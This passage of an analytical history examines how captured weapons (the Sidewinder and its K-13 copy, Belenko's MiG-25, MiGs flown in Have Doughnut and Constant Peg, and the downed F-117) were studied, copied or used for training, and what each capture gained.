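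The missile had only about 24 moving parts, by MiGFlug's count, while the B-29 had some 105,000 parts of all kinds. A copier has to work out the material, exact dimensions and manufacturing method for each moving part. If a factory had a 99 percent chance of getting any one part right at the first attempt, it would have about a 79 percent chance of getting all 24 right, but only about a one in 23,000 chance with 1,000 such parts. Real factories test and correct parts as they go, and some parts are much harder than others, but the number of parts still matters a great deal.

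McLean's team had put the seeker in the missile itself, which helped their own pilots but also meant that the captured missile contained nearly everything a copier needed to know about its guidance. The Sparrow, the Navy's larger missile of the same period, depended on a radar in the aircraft that fired it, so anyone who captured a dud Sparrow would have had only half the system. The Soviet Union's own air-to-air missile, the K-5, followed a radar beam from the fighter, whose pilot had to keep the aircraft pointed at the target throughout the missile's flight.

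Khrushchev watched his designers take the American missile apart and put it back together with a single key. He recalled that Soviet missiles performed just as well but were much heavier and more complicated. Amusing Planet reports that Soviet engineers valued the missile's modular construction, its small heat seeker with a free-running gyroscope, and its methods of steering and stabilization. The modular construction probably also helped them copy the missile, because different teams could work on the seeker, warhead and motor at the same time.

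Gennady Sokolovsky, an engineer at the Soviet missile design bureau Vympel, compared the Sidewinder to "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". He said it had also changed how his colleagues approached later missiles, which suggests that the Soviets gained more than the K-13 from the specimen.

A design that is easy to copy may still have been hard to invent. The US Navy briefly considered infrared guidance in the 1940s and rejected it, partly because early seekers had trouble tracking aircraft. Soviet engineers did not have to settle whether it could work, because the Sidewinder had already shot down MiGs. They still had to make the missing parts, and by Khrushchev's account this was slow and expensive even though they had the rest of the missile.

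### Two captors, one specimen

Amusing Planet dates the K-13's first, limited service to 1960, while other references give 1961. An improved version, the K-13A, followed in 1962 and was the first that Soviet factories produced in large numbers. If the specimen reached Moscow in early 1959, the copy entered limited service between one and almost three years later and reached large-scale production after about three years. The first test firing is harder to date, but if the K-13 was in service in 1960, it must have taken place within two years of the specimen's arrival. The Tu-4 took four and a half to five and a half years to enter service.

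American engineers later found that parts from a K-13 and a Sidewinder were interchangeable and that a missile assembled from both worked. Soviet engineers had evidently copied the dimensions very closely.

China had the Sidewinder first but took much longer to produce a copy. Amusing Planet reports that Chinese engineers dismantled the missile and tried to work out its design. But China's version, the PL-2, was based on the Soviet K-13, whose technology Moscow supplied in 1962 as part of a deal for MiG-21 fighters. China completed successful tests of the PL-2 in 1967, nine years after capturing the original and about five years after receiving Soviet help.

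The difference is unusually good evidence that absorptive capacity matters, because both countries had access to the same specimen. The Soviet Union had fielded the K-5 in 1957 and already had factories, test ranges and engineers for air-to-air missiles. China had set up its missile research academy only in October 1956. In January 1958, Chinese soldiers began training on the R-2, a ballistic missile that the Soviet army had already retired. The comparison isn't perfect, because China had the Sidewinder for only a few months and its industry then suffered from Mao's Great Leap Forward and the withdrawal of Soviet advisers in 1960. But these setbacks probably don't explain the whole difference.

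The Warsaw Pact countries, Cuba, North Vietnam and India all used the K-13, Romania built it under licence, and Pakistan bought the PL-2. North Vietnamese MiG-21s fired K-13s at American aircraft less than a decade after the United States had sent the Sidewinder to Taiwan. Israel captured some K-13s in Sinai in 1967 and put them on its French-built Mirage fighters, but its pilots had no success with them and preferred their cannon or Israeli missiles.

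### The missile in the post

The Sidewinder that the Soviets copied was less effective than its first battles suggested. Taiwan's pilots reportedly scored kills with about 60 percent of their missiles. Young notes that they surprised their opponents, fought at high altitude where a hot engine stood out against cold air, and happened not to fire towards clouds or the sun. Over North Vietnam, the American kill rate had dropped to roughly 10 to 15 percent by late 1968. Crews fired from the wrong positions, rough handling damaged the missiles, and heat from the ground drew them off target. North Vietnamese pilots also knew the missile's specifications, which Young attributes to Soviet espionage, and turned sharply when they saw a launch.

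The K-13 shared many of these limitations. The Americans learned about them in combat and improved the Sidewinder, while Soviet engineers could study only the old design unless they obtained a newer one.

In the autumn of 1967 three men stole a Sidewinder from the West German air base at Neuburg. Amusing Planet names them as Manfred Ramminger, an architect whose construction company was in financial trouble; Josef Linowski, a Polish engineer; and Wolf-Diethardt Knoppe, a West German air force pilot. They entered the base in thick fog and took the missile down the runway in a wheelbarrow to Ramminger's Mercedes. The missile didn't fit, so they broke the rear window, let the end stick out and covered it with a blanket.

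At home in Krefeld, Ramminger took the missile apart, packed it in a crate and sent it by air to Moscow, declaring it as vehicle spare parts. Amusing Planet gives the postage as $483.88, EurAsian Times as $79.25. The crate travelled through Paris and Copenhagen, went back to Düsseldorf by mistake and reached Moscow ten days late. Ramminger received $81,000. A West German court later sentenced the three men to between three and four years in prison.

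EurAsian Times links the theft to the R-13M, an improved K-13 that appeared in 1974. The R-13M was roughly equivalent to the AIM-9G, an improved US Navy Sidewinder. Its seeker was cooled because a warm detector produces electrical noise that hides faint signals. It also had a new proximity fuse, more propellant and better manoeuvrability.

The link between the Sidewinder that Ramminger stole and the R-13M is plausible but weak. Amusing Planet implies that the Soviets wanted an improved Sidewinder, but it doesn't identify which version he stole. If the R-13M was a copy of the stolen missile, it took about seven years, more than twice as long as the K-13A had taken. Soviet designers may instead have used the specimen to check or improve work already under way. They had developed a radar-guided version of the K-13 without a new specimen, starting work in 1962, first launching it in 1963 and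 bringing it into service in 1967.

The Soviet government considered a newer Sidewinder worth a risky theft only a few years after it had mastered the old one, though this does not prove that its engineers were unable to improve the missile themselves. A copier who knows how to build a weapon may not know which faults its owner has since found and fixed. The same would be true of someone who copied a captured onboard model that its owner keeps retraining.

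By the early 1980s the K-13 was far behind the Sidewinder. The AIM-9L version of the Sidewinder, which entered production in 1976, could attack from any direction, including head-on. In August 1981 a Libyan pilot fired a K-13 head-on at an American F-14 over the Gulf of Sidra. The K-13 could not follow a target from that angle, and it missed. Within two minutes the Americans had shot down both Libyan aircraft with AIM-9Ls.

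## The MiG-25 flown to Japan in 1976

The MiG-25, which NATO called the Foxbat, was a Soviet interceptor, a fighter built to climb quickly and shoot down bombers. Japan held one for 67 days in 1976 after its pilot defected. Japanese and American specialists took it apart and learned a great deal, but neither country tried to copy it.

### What the West expected

The MiG-25 first flew in 1964, and its prototypes soon set world records for speed and altitude. Western analysts had little other evidence except photographs, which showed enormous air intakes and a large wing. A large wing helps a light aircraft turn tightly, and analysts assumed the MiG-25 was light because they expected its builders to have used a lot of titanium. It therefore seemed able to outrun and outmanoeuvre Western aircraft.

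In the early 1970s Soviet reconnaissance MiG-25s flew over Sinai, which Israel then controlled, and Israeli fighters could not catch them. Observers tracked one at 3.2 times the speed of sound. HistoryNet describes a "Foxbat hysteria" in the West and credits the MiG-25 with keeping the SR-71, an American spy plane, out of Soviet airspace for several years. The claim about the SR-71 is doubtful, because the United States had stopped sending spy planes over the Soviet Union after losing one there in 1960.

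The US Air Force was already planning the fighter that became the F-15. Fear of the MiG-25 made the project more urgent and helped the Air Force argue for a large, fast and expensive aircraft. The United States also began developing the Seekbat, a 1,300-pound missile for targets as high as 80,000 feet, but never put it into service. The F-15 first flew in 1972 and reached its first combat wing in January 1976. When Western specialists first got access to a MiG-25 eight months later, it was too late to change the F-15's basic design.

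### Belenko's landing

On 6 September 1976, Viktor Belenko, a 29-year-old lieutenant based near Vladivostok, left a training flight and headed for Japan. RallyPoint's *The MiG Incident Part 1 of 5*, which summarizes Japanese newspaper reports, says that Japanese radar detected him at 1:11 pm and that two Phantom fighters took off nine minutes later. They failed to intercept him. According to Facts on File's *MiG-25 Pilot Defects* (1976), the MiG flew so low that it disappeared from Japanese radar for 26 minutes.

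Belenko could not find the military airfield he was looking for, so he landed at the civil airport in Hakodate at 1:55 pm and ran off the end of the runway. HistoryNet reports that he had 30 seconds of fuel left and had brought the aircraft's training manual. He fired two warning shots with a pistol to keep airport workers away. He had written a statement asking for asylum in the United States, and he flew there on 9 September.

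The Japanese news agency Kyodo later reported that CIA agents had been in touch with Belenko before the flight. The CIA declined to comment, according to a press clipping in its files. Belenko told Soviet diplomats in Washington that the defection was his own decision and carefully planned, according to a cable in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *MIG-25 Incident (4)* (1976).

### Sixty-seven days in Japan

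Japan's foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, called the aircraft a "jackpot", but his government was afraid of provoking Moscow. Cables in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Japan* (1976) show that Japan required that the public not see Americans taking part and that the aircraft eventually be returned. The American embassy suggested adding three Japanese American civilians from the Pentagon to the Japanese team. Officially, Japan was holding the MiG-25 to investigate a violation of its airspace.

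An American team of 11 began hands-on work at Hakodate on 19 September, almost two weeks after the landing. While workers dismantled the aircraft, the team took X-rays, metal samples and clay impressions. On 24 September an American C-5 transport carried the MiG to Hyakuri, an air base near Tokyo, where the team could switch on its electronics and run its engines with the aircraft tied down.

The Americans did not have time for every test they wanted. Japan's foreign ministry wanted direct American access to end when the new foreign minister, Zentaro Kosaka, met his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko, in New York at the end of September. The State Department asked for several more days, pointing out that Western countries had examined stray Soviet and East European aircraft thoroughly before returning them, sometimes without many of their components. The final test plan left out measurements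 of exhaust heat and of how strongly the aircraft reflected radar, although the Americans had asked for both.

Gromyko accused Japan of offering the aircraft to the Americans as a prize and threatened a contest over which side could apply more pressure. Between the defection and 30 September, the Soviets seized six Japanese fishing boats, according to a news agency report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. The Japanese had planned to return the aircraft in mid-October, but Air & Space Forces Magazine dates its loading onto a Soviet freighter to 12 November. It went back in 30 crates, with some parts missing. Japan billed the Soviet Union $40,000 for crating and for damage at Hakodate, and the Soviets asked for $10 million, but neither side is known to have paid.

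### What the teardown found

By 24 September, the teardown had generally confirmed earlier American assessments, according to an American intelligence note of that date in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had estimated the top speed almost exactly. Its largest errors were underestimates of the radar and of the aircraft's speed near the ground. Popular accounts instead describe the teardown as a shock to the West, which they say had overestimated the aircraft.

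| | DIA's earlier estimate | Belenko's aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed at high altitude, with missiles | Mach 2.80 | Mach 2.83 |
| Top speed at high altitude, without missiles | Mach 3.0 | Mach 3.0 |
| Top speed at sea level | 540 knots | 640 knots |
| Power of the main radar transmitter | 200 kW | 600–800 kW |

The speeds for Belenko's aircraft are the limits he reported, and the radar power is a rough estimate from the components.

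People who had imagined the MiG-25 as a nimble fighter therefore had to revise their view the most. Sources in Japan's Defense Agency called it a "flying tank". It weighed about 20 tons empty, much more than they had expected, and had no gun. The DIA also found that the pilot had a poor view, because he sat level with the wide air intakes, with a solid bulkhead behind him and no rear-view mirror. According to Belenko, the aircraft could turn at no more than 2.2 times the force of gravity with full tanks, while the F-15's designers aimed for more than seven.

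The specialists used magnets, hardness tests and chemical analysis to identify the aircraft's metals. The main structure of the wing, the upper fuselage and the fuel tanks were welded steel. Titanium was used in only a few places, such as the outer leading edges of the wing and parts of the engine.

Steel is heavy, but it solved a real problem. Air heats up when a fast aircraft brings it to a stop, and its temperature, measured from absolute zero, rises with the square of the Mach number:

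temperature of the stopped air = temperature of the surrounding air × (1 + 0.2 × Mach number²)

The air at high altitude is about −56 °C (217 kelvins), and at Mach 2.8 the formula gives about 280 °C (557 kelvins). Ordinary aluminium alloys lose much of their strength well below that. Titanium keeps its strength and weighs little more than half as much as steel, but is difficult to work, and HistoryNet notes that the Soviets were short on titanium technology. Their factories could weld steel, and welded tanks needed no sealant that might fail in the heat. The DIA thought the steel skin probably also explained the unexpectedly high speed at sea level, where the air is dense and pushes hard on the structure.

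Much of the MiG-25's electronics used miniature vacuum tubes, which Western designers were replacing with transistors. Tubes were bulky, but they tolerated heat better, so the equipment needed less cooling. In a nuclear war, they would also have been more likely to survive the electromagnetic pulse from an explosion.

The radar's main transmitter had three to four times the power that the DIA had estimated. A radar signal weakens on its way to the target and again on its way back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. The extra power therefore lets a radar detect the same target only 1.3 to 1.4 times as far away. The benefit is larger if the target is jamming. The jammer's signal travels one way and falls only with the square of the distance, so the echo rises above the jamming 1.7 to 2 times as far away.

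The radar also used two frequency bands, so if an enemy jammed the main one, the other could still measure the target's distance. But the DIA found no sign that it could "look down", meaning pick out a low-flying aircraft from the echoes of the ground below. The MiG-25 was dangerous to bombers at high altitude but much less effective against low-flying ones.

**Engines and range.** The MiG-25's engine, the R-15, came from a design for a high-altitude cruise missile, which flies only once and so doesn't need a durable engine. The engines could push the aircraft past Mach 3, but the flight at Mach 3.2 over Sinai ruined them. Pilots could set the autopilot to no more than Mach 2.7. Belenko put the combat radius at only about 300 km.

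These limits mattered less for an interceptor than for other fighters, because it only had to make a short dash at a target that ground radar had already found. A data link let ground controllers steer the aircraft without the pilot touching the controls, though in 1976 Soviet units used this only in training. The pilot's poor view also mattered less in this kind of flying.

The MiG-25's crude construction amazed Japanese air force experts, according to a cable in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, and the DIA noted rough fasteners that increased drag. But the DIA also described the radar's antenna as far more advanced than the MiG-21's. It concluded that Soviet designers preferred simple methods and used sophisticated ones only where they had to. They reused many MiG-21 parts for the same reason.

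Time's *Intelligence Bonanza or Bust* reported that American experts considered the aircraft "a clinker" and described it as an early version. The DIA found that the factory had built it between December 1975 and March 1976, so it was not an early version. Calling it a clinker is fair only if one judges the MiG-25 as a dogfighter. The Soviets had designed it with the American B-70 in mind, a planned Mach 3 bomber that never entered service. The Japanese experts thought the MiG-25 was still one of the world's top fighters, despite its outmoded equipment.

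### A better estimate instead of a copy

The United States had little reason to copy the MiG-25. It already had the F-15 and had built a faster aircraft, the SR-71, out of titanium. It also faced no Soviet bomber that flew at Mach 3. Japan had promised to return the aircraft and could not have copied it in 67 days.

The Americans gained most from the radar. They learned its approximate power, measured one of its operating frequencies at 9,327 MHz, and found that ground crews could switch between four frequencies by changing a filter and some switch settings. Photographs of the aircraft could not have given jammer designers these details. Although the Americans flew other captured Soviet fighters in mock combat, no Western pilot flew Belenko's.

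The pilot also helped them correct their estimates of Soviet units. An American intelligence report from that month, whose source is blacked out but was presumably Belenko, describes a regiment that should have had 36 interceptors but had only 25. The regiment had begun receiving MiG-25s in August 1975 and did not expect to be fully ready for combat until two years later. Someone who only counted regiments would have overestimated the threat, even with perfect figures for the aircraft.

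### The Soviet response

The Soviet Union had to assume that the Americans had learned everything they could from the aircraft. One urgent problem was its identification equipment, which answers a coded radio signal so that friendly forces do not shoot. The Americans had listed this equipment for examination. The Soviets could change the codes quickly, but replacing the equipment was a much larger job because aircraft, ships and missile batteries all needed compatible sets. Russian accounts often put the cost of the defection at about two billion roubles, but this figure is hard to check.

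In November 1976 the Soviet government ordered an improved interceptor, the MiG-25PD. It had better engines and a new radar, the Sapfir-25, which could detect targets flying below the aircraft. Later aircraft also had a sensor that detected targets by their heat. Production began in 1978 or 1979, depending on the account, and continued until 1984. From 1979 the Soviets also upgraded surviving older interceptors to a similar standard. The first improved aircraft came two to three years after the defection, but the rest of the fleet took longer because workers had to refit each aircraft by hand rather than send out a software update.

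The Soviets could respond this quickly because they were able to build on existing work. They based the Sapfir-25 on the radar of a smaller fighter, the MiG-23. American intelligence reported on 29 September 1976, while Belenko's aircraft was still at Hyakuri, that the MiG-23's radar could distinguish targets from the ground below them. The MiG-25's successor, the MiG-31, had first flown a year before the defection, and it entered service in 1981. An owner with no replacement under way would probably have needed more than two or three years.

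## American tests of Soviet fighters, from Have Doughnut to Constant Peg

By 1976 American pilots had been flying Soviet fighters for more than 20 years, although no Western pilot flew Belenko's MiG-25. The Americans started with a MiG-15 in which a North Korean pilot, No Kum Sok, defected in September 1953. In the 1960s they faced the newer MiG-17 and MiG-21 over North Vietnam, and at first the United States had neither to practise against. The USAF Fighter Weapons School had to use an old American F-86H in place of the MiG for its *Air Combat Tactics Evaluation* of 1965.

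### Borrowed aircraft

Israel obtained a MiG-21 by arranging a defection. According to the National Archives' *Throw a Nickel on the Grass and Have a Doughnut*, Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, offered an Iraqi captain, Munir Radfa, $1 million, citizenship and a job, and agreed to smuggle his family out of Iraq. On 16 August 1966 Radfa flew 560 miles to Israel. Two Jordanian fighters intercepted him but let him continue after Syria told Jordan that the aircraft was Syrian. The MiG was almost new, with 135 flying hours, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *January 23, 1968*.

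Israeli pilots flew the MiG against their own fighters, and in May 1967 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, began to argue that the United States should do the same. Israel agreed to lend the aircraft and in return began to receive the F-4 Phantom, then the main American fighter, which Washington had been reluctant to sell. The loan ran from 23 January to 8 April 1968, according to Richelson (2013), who edited a collection of declassified documents for the National Security Archive. The Americans tested the MiG at Groom Lake, the secret Nevada airfield better known as Area 51, and called the project Have Doughnut.

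Tests of two MiG-17s followed in early 1969, under the names Have Drill and Have Ferry. By the usual account, two Syrian pilots had landed the planes in Israel by mistake the summer before. The Have Drill aircraft was a licensed copy, built in Poland in 1956 and 1957.

The Air Force still does not disclose how it got the MiGs it flew in the 1970s and 1980s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Constant Peg* (2007) mentions defectors and notes that Egypt, which had bought its aircraft from Moscow, became an American ally in the late 1970s.

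### Testing an aircraft that might break at any time

The Have Doughnut team had one MiG-21 and no spare parts, so it planned each flight as if it might be the last. The Foreign Technology Division's *HAVE DOUGHNUT-TACTICAL* (1969), the declassified report on the mock combat, gives first priority to fights with the F-4 and the F-105, the main American aircraft over North Vietnam. Precise measurements of performance came second, and fights with other American types last. Ground crews towed the MiG to and from the runway to save its tyres and brakes. The team flew it 102 times between 8 February and 30 March 1968, about two flights a day.

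Technicians added American instruments, a radio, cameras and recorders to the MiG-21. They also made two wooden pylons and hung a training Sidewinder from each, in place of the K-13s a MiG-21 would have carried in combat. The Sidewinder was a close substitute because the K-13 was a copy of it.

To compare acceleration, two pilots flew side by side at the same speed and opened their throttles at the same moment. At 10,000 feet, without afterburners, an F-4 took 38 seconds to get from 300 to 450 knots and the MiG took 51. The pilots compared climbs in a similar way.

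The mock fights began with one American aircraft against the MiG, flying moves the pilots had agreed on beforehand. Later fights involved two or four American aircraft, and the pilots manoeuvred more freely. On four flights the MiG started behind an F-4, between one and two nautical miles back and closing at 50 to 100 knots. Each time the F-4 pilot entered a descending spiral, turning at six times the force of gravity, and the MiG pilot could not get into position for a kill.

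F-4 crews also flew 24 interceptions to test how well their radar could detect the MiG. On average they picked it up at 20 nautical miles from the front, 25 from behind and 35 from the side. Since echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, these ranges imply that the MiG reflected about nine times as much radar energy from the side as from the front.

### Strengths and weaknesses

The MiG-21's worst weakness was its limited speed at low altitude. Below 15,000 feet, it began to shake violently as it neared 595 knots, just under the speed of sound, until the pilot could no longer read the instruments. An American pilot in trouble could therefore dive and outrun it. Above about 510 knots, the controls became so heavy that the MiG's pilot could not pull up sharply.

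The pilot could see nothing in a 50-degree cone behind the aircraft. The gunsight was useless in turns above 3 g, and the cannon had only 60 rounds. The engine took 14 seconds to go from idle to full power on the ground, so pilots had trouble holding formation.

The MiG-21 was small and left no smoke trail, so American pilots found it extremely hard to spot. It could turn harder than any of the main American fighters, though it lost speed quickly when it did. The test pilots also praised its reliability. According to the National Archives, they could often fly it three times a day, and mechanics only had to change tyres, brakes and an oil filter and fix three minor electrical faults.

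The comparisons gave each American type its own advice:

| American aircraft | Acceleration against the MiG-21 | Turning against the MiG-21 | Advice to pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-4 | Better up to 30,000 feet | Worse at first, but keeps its speed longer | Stay fast and low, and use climbs and dives |
| F-105 | About equal at low altitude | Worse | Attack from behind, then leave |
| F-104 | Slightly better | Worse | Attack at high speed, then leave |
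| F-100 | Much worse | Worse | Avoid turning fights |
| F-111 | Worse, except above the MiG's low-altitude speed limit | Worse | Avoid manoeuvring fights |
| F-5 | Equal, or slightly worse with afterburner | About equal | Can fight it, and can imitate it in training |

Some of the test results corrected earlier estimates. American performance charts had credited the MiG-21 with a better climb than the F-4, but in the tests the F-4 climbed better up to 35,000 feet. Overall, though, the Foreign Technology Division found that the estimates had been about right and concluded that the existing tactics against the MiG-21 were sound.

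The two MiG-17s flew 224 times and lost only two missions to faults. *Have drill & Have ferry & Have doughnut* (2007), a reposted set of Air Force briefing slides, contains blunt advice on fighting them. American pilots could not out-turn a MiG-17 at 300 to 350 knots, but they had the advantage above 450 knots. At very high speed, the MiG's pilot needed both hands to move the stick. The testers also found that the MiG-17's gun-aiming radar set off the American cockpit warning light for anti-aircraft guns, so a pilot who trusted the light would have looked for the threat on the ground.

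### Did the tests raise American kill ratios?

A kill ratio is the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each aircraft lost in air combat. Angevine's *Adapting to Disruption* (2020) counts 118 North Vietnamese MiGs and 55 American aircraft lost between 1965 and 1968, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. The United States then stopped bombing the North and fought few air battles there until 1972, so the figures before and after 1969 come from two separate campaigns.

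The Aviation Geek Club's *A Memorable Day* gives the Navy 34 victories and 14 losses before the halt. For the Air Force, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Have Doughnut* (2010) gives 137 victories and 65 losses over the whole war. Combining these with Angevine's totals gives a rough division by service:

| | Before the bombing halt | After the bombing halt |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | 34 victories, 14 losses (2.4 to 1) | about 25 victories, 2 or 3 losses (8 to 12 to 1) |
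| Air Force | about 84 victories, 41 losses (2.0 to 1) | about 53 victories, 24 losses (2.2 to 1) |

These ratios can change sharply with a single loss, as the Navy's later figure shows. Historic Wings (2013) gives 12.5 to 1, which would mean two losses for 25 victories. But HistoryNet counts three Navy losses after 10 May 1972 alone, and a third loss lowers the ratio to about 8 to 1. Eight of the Navy's victories came on 10 May.

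The Navy and the Air Force both took part in Have Doughnut, but only the Navy's kill ratio rose much. The improvement therefore probably came mainly from something the Navy did or the conditions it fought under, rather than from knowledge of the MiGs.

From August to November 1968, Captain Frank Ault led a Navy review of the failures of its air-to-air missiles. The Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* found that American pilots had fired almost 600 missiles and could expect about one kill for every ten attempts. Prewar tests had indicated that the two main missiles would hit 65 to 71 percent of the time. According to Angevine, nearly all of those tests used drones that flew high and did not manoeuvre. Ault blamed many of the failures on F-4 crews who had too little training in air combat.

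The Navy then set up a fighter school, Topgun, whose first class graduated in April 1969. Students practised against aircraft similar to the MiGs in size and performance, and more than 200 students had returned to their squadrons by mid-1972. Air Force pilots still trained only against aircraft like their own. In the early 1960s their standard course had included more than 100 missions against ground targets and six against other aircraft.

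The Have Doughnut team had recommended that the Air Force use F-5s to stand in for the MiG-21 in training. The Air Force formed its first squadron of mock opponents only in 1972, initially with T-38 trainers, and gave it F-5s in 1975, after the Vietnam War. The Air Force had an accurate description of the enemy's fighter long before most of its pilots could practise against anything similar.

Sayers, a former military analyst who wrote HistoryNet's account, doubts that even Topgun explains the difference. Navy aircraft approached from the sea, where radar ships could warn them of MiGs. Most Air Force bombers came overland from Thailand with little radar cover, and MiG-21s ambushed them from behind. In 81 percent of all American aircraft losses in air combat, the crew noticed the attack too late or not at all, and knowing how tightly a MiG-21 turns would not have helped those who never saw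 it.

In August 1972 the Air Force opened Teaball, a centre in Thailand that combined radar and intercepted radio messages to warn pilots of MiGs. From then on the Air Force shot down 26 MiGs and lost six aircraft, at least half of them while Teaball's communications were down. Hankins (2013) concludes that the Navy's Topgun training brought a real improvement, but that Teaball did more.

The MiG tests may still have helped. Some F-4 crews trained against a real MiG-17 before going to Vietnam in 1972, and seven of the eight MiGs the Navy shot down on 10 May were MiG-17s. Air & Space Forces Magazine says only that the knowledge "surely contributed" and gives most of the credit to the pilots. Even a contribution is hard to demonstrate, because the Navy changed its training, missiles and radar in the same years.

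### Constant Peg

Testing one or two aircraft could inform the manuals, but few pilots got to fly against them. In the mid-1970s Major Gail Peck, an Air Force tactics officer, proposed a squadron of real MiGs for training. A general offered to find the aircraft if Peck could find an airfield, and the Air Force built one at Tonopah in the Nevada desert. The programme, Constant Peg, officially began in 1977, too late to affect the fighting over Vietnam. Its MiGs flew from Tonopah from July 1979 to March 1988.

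The instructors first wanted to cure "buck fever", the shock of seeing a MiG up close. On the first flight, a visiting pilot flew beside the MiG while its pilot showed what it could do. Visiting pilots then practised attacking and escaping one against one, and later in larger groups. The instructors used Soviet tactics, including close direction from ground controllers.

*Project CONSTANT PEG* (2022), a briefing on the squadron's history, reports that students said they had learned to spot small fighters, never slow down, use climbs and dives, and avoid long turning fights. The Have Doughnut team had given nearly the same advice in 1969. Constant Peg gave pilots practice in following this advice, which a pilot could know for years without being able to apply it in a fight.

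The squadron had eight MiGs in 1980 and 27 at its peak in 1985, by then all MiG-21s and MiG-23s. It flew 15,500 sorties and recorded 5,930 "exposures" of aircrew to the MiGs. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *CONSTANT PEG* describes this as almost 6,000 people trained, though the total may count people twice if they returned for another course.

### Flying without manuals or spares

Constant Peg's pilots had no simulators or two-seat MiGs to learn in, and they had to write their own flight manuals. A new pilot studied the cockpit, taxied the MiG at low and high speed, and then took off alone, with an instructor following in another aircraft.

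Former members say the squadron had about 100 serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours. The briefing lists five serious MiG accidents, and 15,500 sorties of about 20 minutes each come to roughly 5,200 hours, which gives a similar rate of about one accident per 1,000 hours. Navy Lieutenant Melvin Brown and Air Force Captain Mark Postai died in crashes, and Sergeant Rey Hernandez died in an accident on the ground. In 1987 Herbert Carlisle ejected from a spinning MiG-23, and his parachute opened only after he had fallen below the tops of the surrounding mountains.

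Pilots feared the MiG-23 and mechanics struggled to maintain it, because the structure that held its swing wings tended to crack. Some MiG engines lasted only 500 hours. Soviet units could get new ones from the factory, but the Americans had to recondition theirs. The squadron's maintenance staff, which grew to 210 people, took parts from other aircraft, made some themselves, and fitted American hydraulic pumps that one former officer said "looked about right".

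Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the squadron, when it was once running low on MiG-21 brakes, sent some worn ones away to be copied. Six weeks later it received a new set that reproduced the wear exactly. The copier had measured the parts correctly but didn't know their original size. Tupolev's engineers could avoid some mistakes of this kind by comparing two B-29s from the same batch.

### An opponent for as long as it works

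The United States had no reason to build MiG-21s and would have struggled to keep more of them flying, but it practiced for years with the ones it had. Practicing with a captured weapon requires much less than copying it. The captor needs people who can operate and maintain the weapon, but it does not need to know how the maker produced the alloys or machined the engine.

Other captured weapons served the same purpose. In tests reported under the name Have Cargo, American crews tested whether their flares would draw away Soviet K-13 missiles (Foreign Technology Division, 1974). Richelson writes that the Air Force assembled real Soviet radars and replicas at Groom Lake to imitate a Soviet air defence network.

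The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force says many people credit Constant Peg with part of the American success in the 1991 Gulf War, when Air Force pilots destroyed 40 Iraqi fighters and lost no aircraft to them. Only 12 of the 40 were MiG-21s or MiG-23s, the types Constant Peg still flew in its last years. By 1991, American pilots also had airborne radar to warn them of attacks, so the training was at most one cause among several.

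A captured weapon used as a practice opponent becomes less useful as it wears out and as its original owner replaces it. Soviet units began flying the MiG-29 in the early 1980s, but Constant Peg never had one. The United States acquired 21 of them from Moldova in October 1997. Smithsonian Magazine reports that workers took them apart and sent them by transport aircraft to the national intelligence center in Dayton, Ohio, where specialists analysed them. Wear would matter less to a captor who could run a captured drone's software in simulation, but the original owner could still change the software.

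## The F-117 wreckage of 1999 and the spread of stealth

The F-117 Nighthawk was the first combat aircraft designed mainly to hide from radar. Lockheed built 59 at $45 million each. They flew more than 1,200 sorties in the 1991 Gulf War without damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Fighter's Crash Reveals a Design's Limits* (1999). On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, a Serbian battery shot one down with a type of missile dating from the 1960s. Less than 12 years later, China flew its own stealth fighter, the J-20, and many people have assumed that the wreck helped.

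### Seventeen seconds of radar

A missile battery gives away its position when its radar transmits, and some NATO aircraft carried missiles that homed on such signals. Dragan Matić, the sergeant who fired at the F-117, said his battery switched on its missile radar for no more than 17 seconds. By his account, reported in The Aviationist's *Vega 31* (2014), the Serbs detected the aircraft at 50 to 60 km, and their missile hit it about 8 miles (13 km) away. According to a military source in CBS News' *F-117*, three early warning radars had tracked the aircraft and sent their data to the missile site.

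American mistakes probably contributed to the shootdown too. Lambeth (2002), in *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge*, writes that F-117s had flown from Italy along much the same routes four nights in a row, because NATO's supreme commander had banned flights over Bosnia. Commanders had also recalled the fighters whose radar-seeking missiles might have deterred the battery from transmitting. The aircraft assigned to jam the Serbian radars was 80 to 100 miles away and poorly lined up with them.

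An ordinary banked turn can make the F-117's radar echo a hundred times stronger. Detection range grows with the fourth root of the echo, so a radar that detects the aircraft at 10 km in level flight could detect it at about 32 km in the turn. The echo also jumps when the bomb doors open.

The Serbs used tactics to shoot down an F-117 in 1999, without ever having examined one. The wreckage was therefore worth most to countries that wanted stealth aircraft of their own.

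### Why the wreck survived

The aircraft came down on farmland about 28 miles northwest of Belgrade, and a rescue team picked up the pilot before dawn. John Loh, a retired general who had led the Air Force's Tactical Air Command, was surprised that nobody bombed the wreckage, since the standing procedure was to destroy anything valuable. F-15E fighter-bomber crews stood ready to attack it, but by the time the Air Force had confirmed the location, civilians and a CNN crew were there. Securing a crash site was much easier in the United States. When an F-117 crashed at an air show near Baltimore in 1997, the Air Force closed off the area and hauled the wreckage away.

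Paul Kaminski, the Air Force's first F-117 programme manager, acknowledged that the aircraft's technology might no longer be the most advanced in the United States, but he thought parts of it were still ahead of what some potential adversaries had. Lambeth reports that Kaminski was less worried about the wreck putting other F-117s at risk than about it eventually helping an adversary develop stealth.

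Local people collected pieces of the wreckage, some the size of small cars, as souvenirs, according to CBS News' *Chinese Stealth Jet May Use U.S. Technology*, an Associated Press report from January 2011. Belgrade's aviation museum has the left wing, the cockpit canopy, the ejection seat, and the pilot's helmet and radio. The museum's deputy director said that Chinese, Russian and American delegations had visited but had shown no interest in taking any of it.

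On 2 April 1999 the Yugoslav government announced that it would give pieces of the wreckage to Russia. The Aviationist mentions reports that some went there for research on detecting stealth aircraft.

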